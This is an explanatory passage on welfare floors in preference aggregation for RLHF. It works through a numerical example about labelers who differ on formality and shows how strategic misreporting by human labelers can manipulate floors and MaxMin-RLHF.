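A designer can protect such people by maximizing total welfare subject to a minimum for each person, called a *welfare floor*. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is the same as maximizing a weighted total in which anyone who would otherwise fall below their floor gets extra weight. A floor of zero ensures that nobody does worse than with coin flips. The designer can also set each person's floor at what they would get from the random draw, so that nobody loses by giving up the draw.

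In the example about formality, the three approaches give the following results when everyone is honest:

| Rule | Labeler who likes formality | Each of the other nine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | −3.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Highest total, with floors at the draw's level | −2.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Highest total, with floors at zero | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 |

On Community Alignment, the floors removed the cases of harm but lowered average welfare, more so as they rose toward zero. A small number of people who needed protection accounted for most of the decrease.

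Floors can also limit the damage from a lie. Suppose one of the nine labelers who dislike formality gives it a weight of −9 instead of −1. Without floors, a system that maximizes the total would always give the informal answer. The liar's welfare would rise from 0.25 to 0.5, and the true total would fall from 2.5 to zero. With floors at zero, the system must keep the welfare of the labeler who likes formality from falling below zero, so the liar's welfare would rise only to 0.26 and the true total would fall only to 2.37.

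But a floor depends on what labelers report, so they can manipulate it too by lying. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows this for MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the welfare of the worst-off labeler. Suppose one labeler values only accuracy, with a weight of 1, and another gives accuracy and humor weights of 0.5 each. Answer A, with 0.5 units of each feature, gives both labelers 0.5. Answer B, with 0.75 units of accuracy and no humor, gives the first labeler 0.75 and the second 0.375. The method picks A. If the first labeler falsely reports a weight of −1 for humor, A appears to give that labeler 0, and the method picks B.

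A hostile labeler can do more damage by reporting the exact opposite of an honest labeler's preferences. If each labeler's welfare has a floor of zero, the system is not allowed to harm either of them, but anything that helps one appears to harm the other, so the honest labeler's welfare must be exactly zero. If an eleventh labeler did this to the nine who dislike formality, none of the nine could do better than with coin flips.
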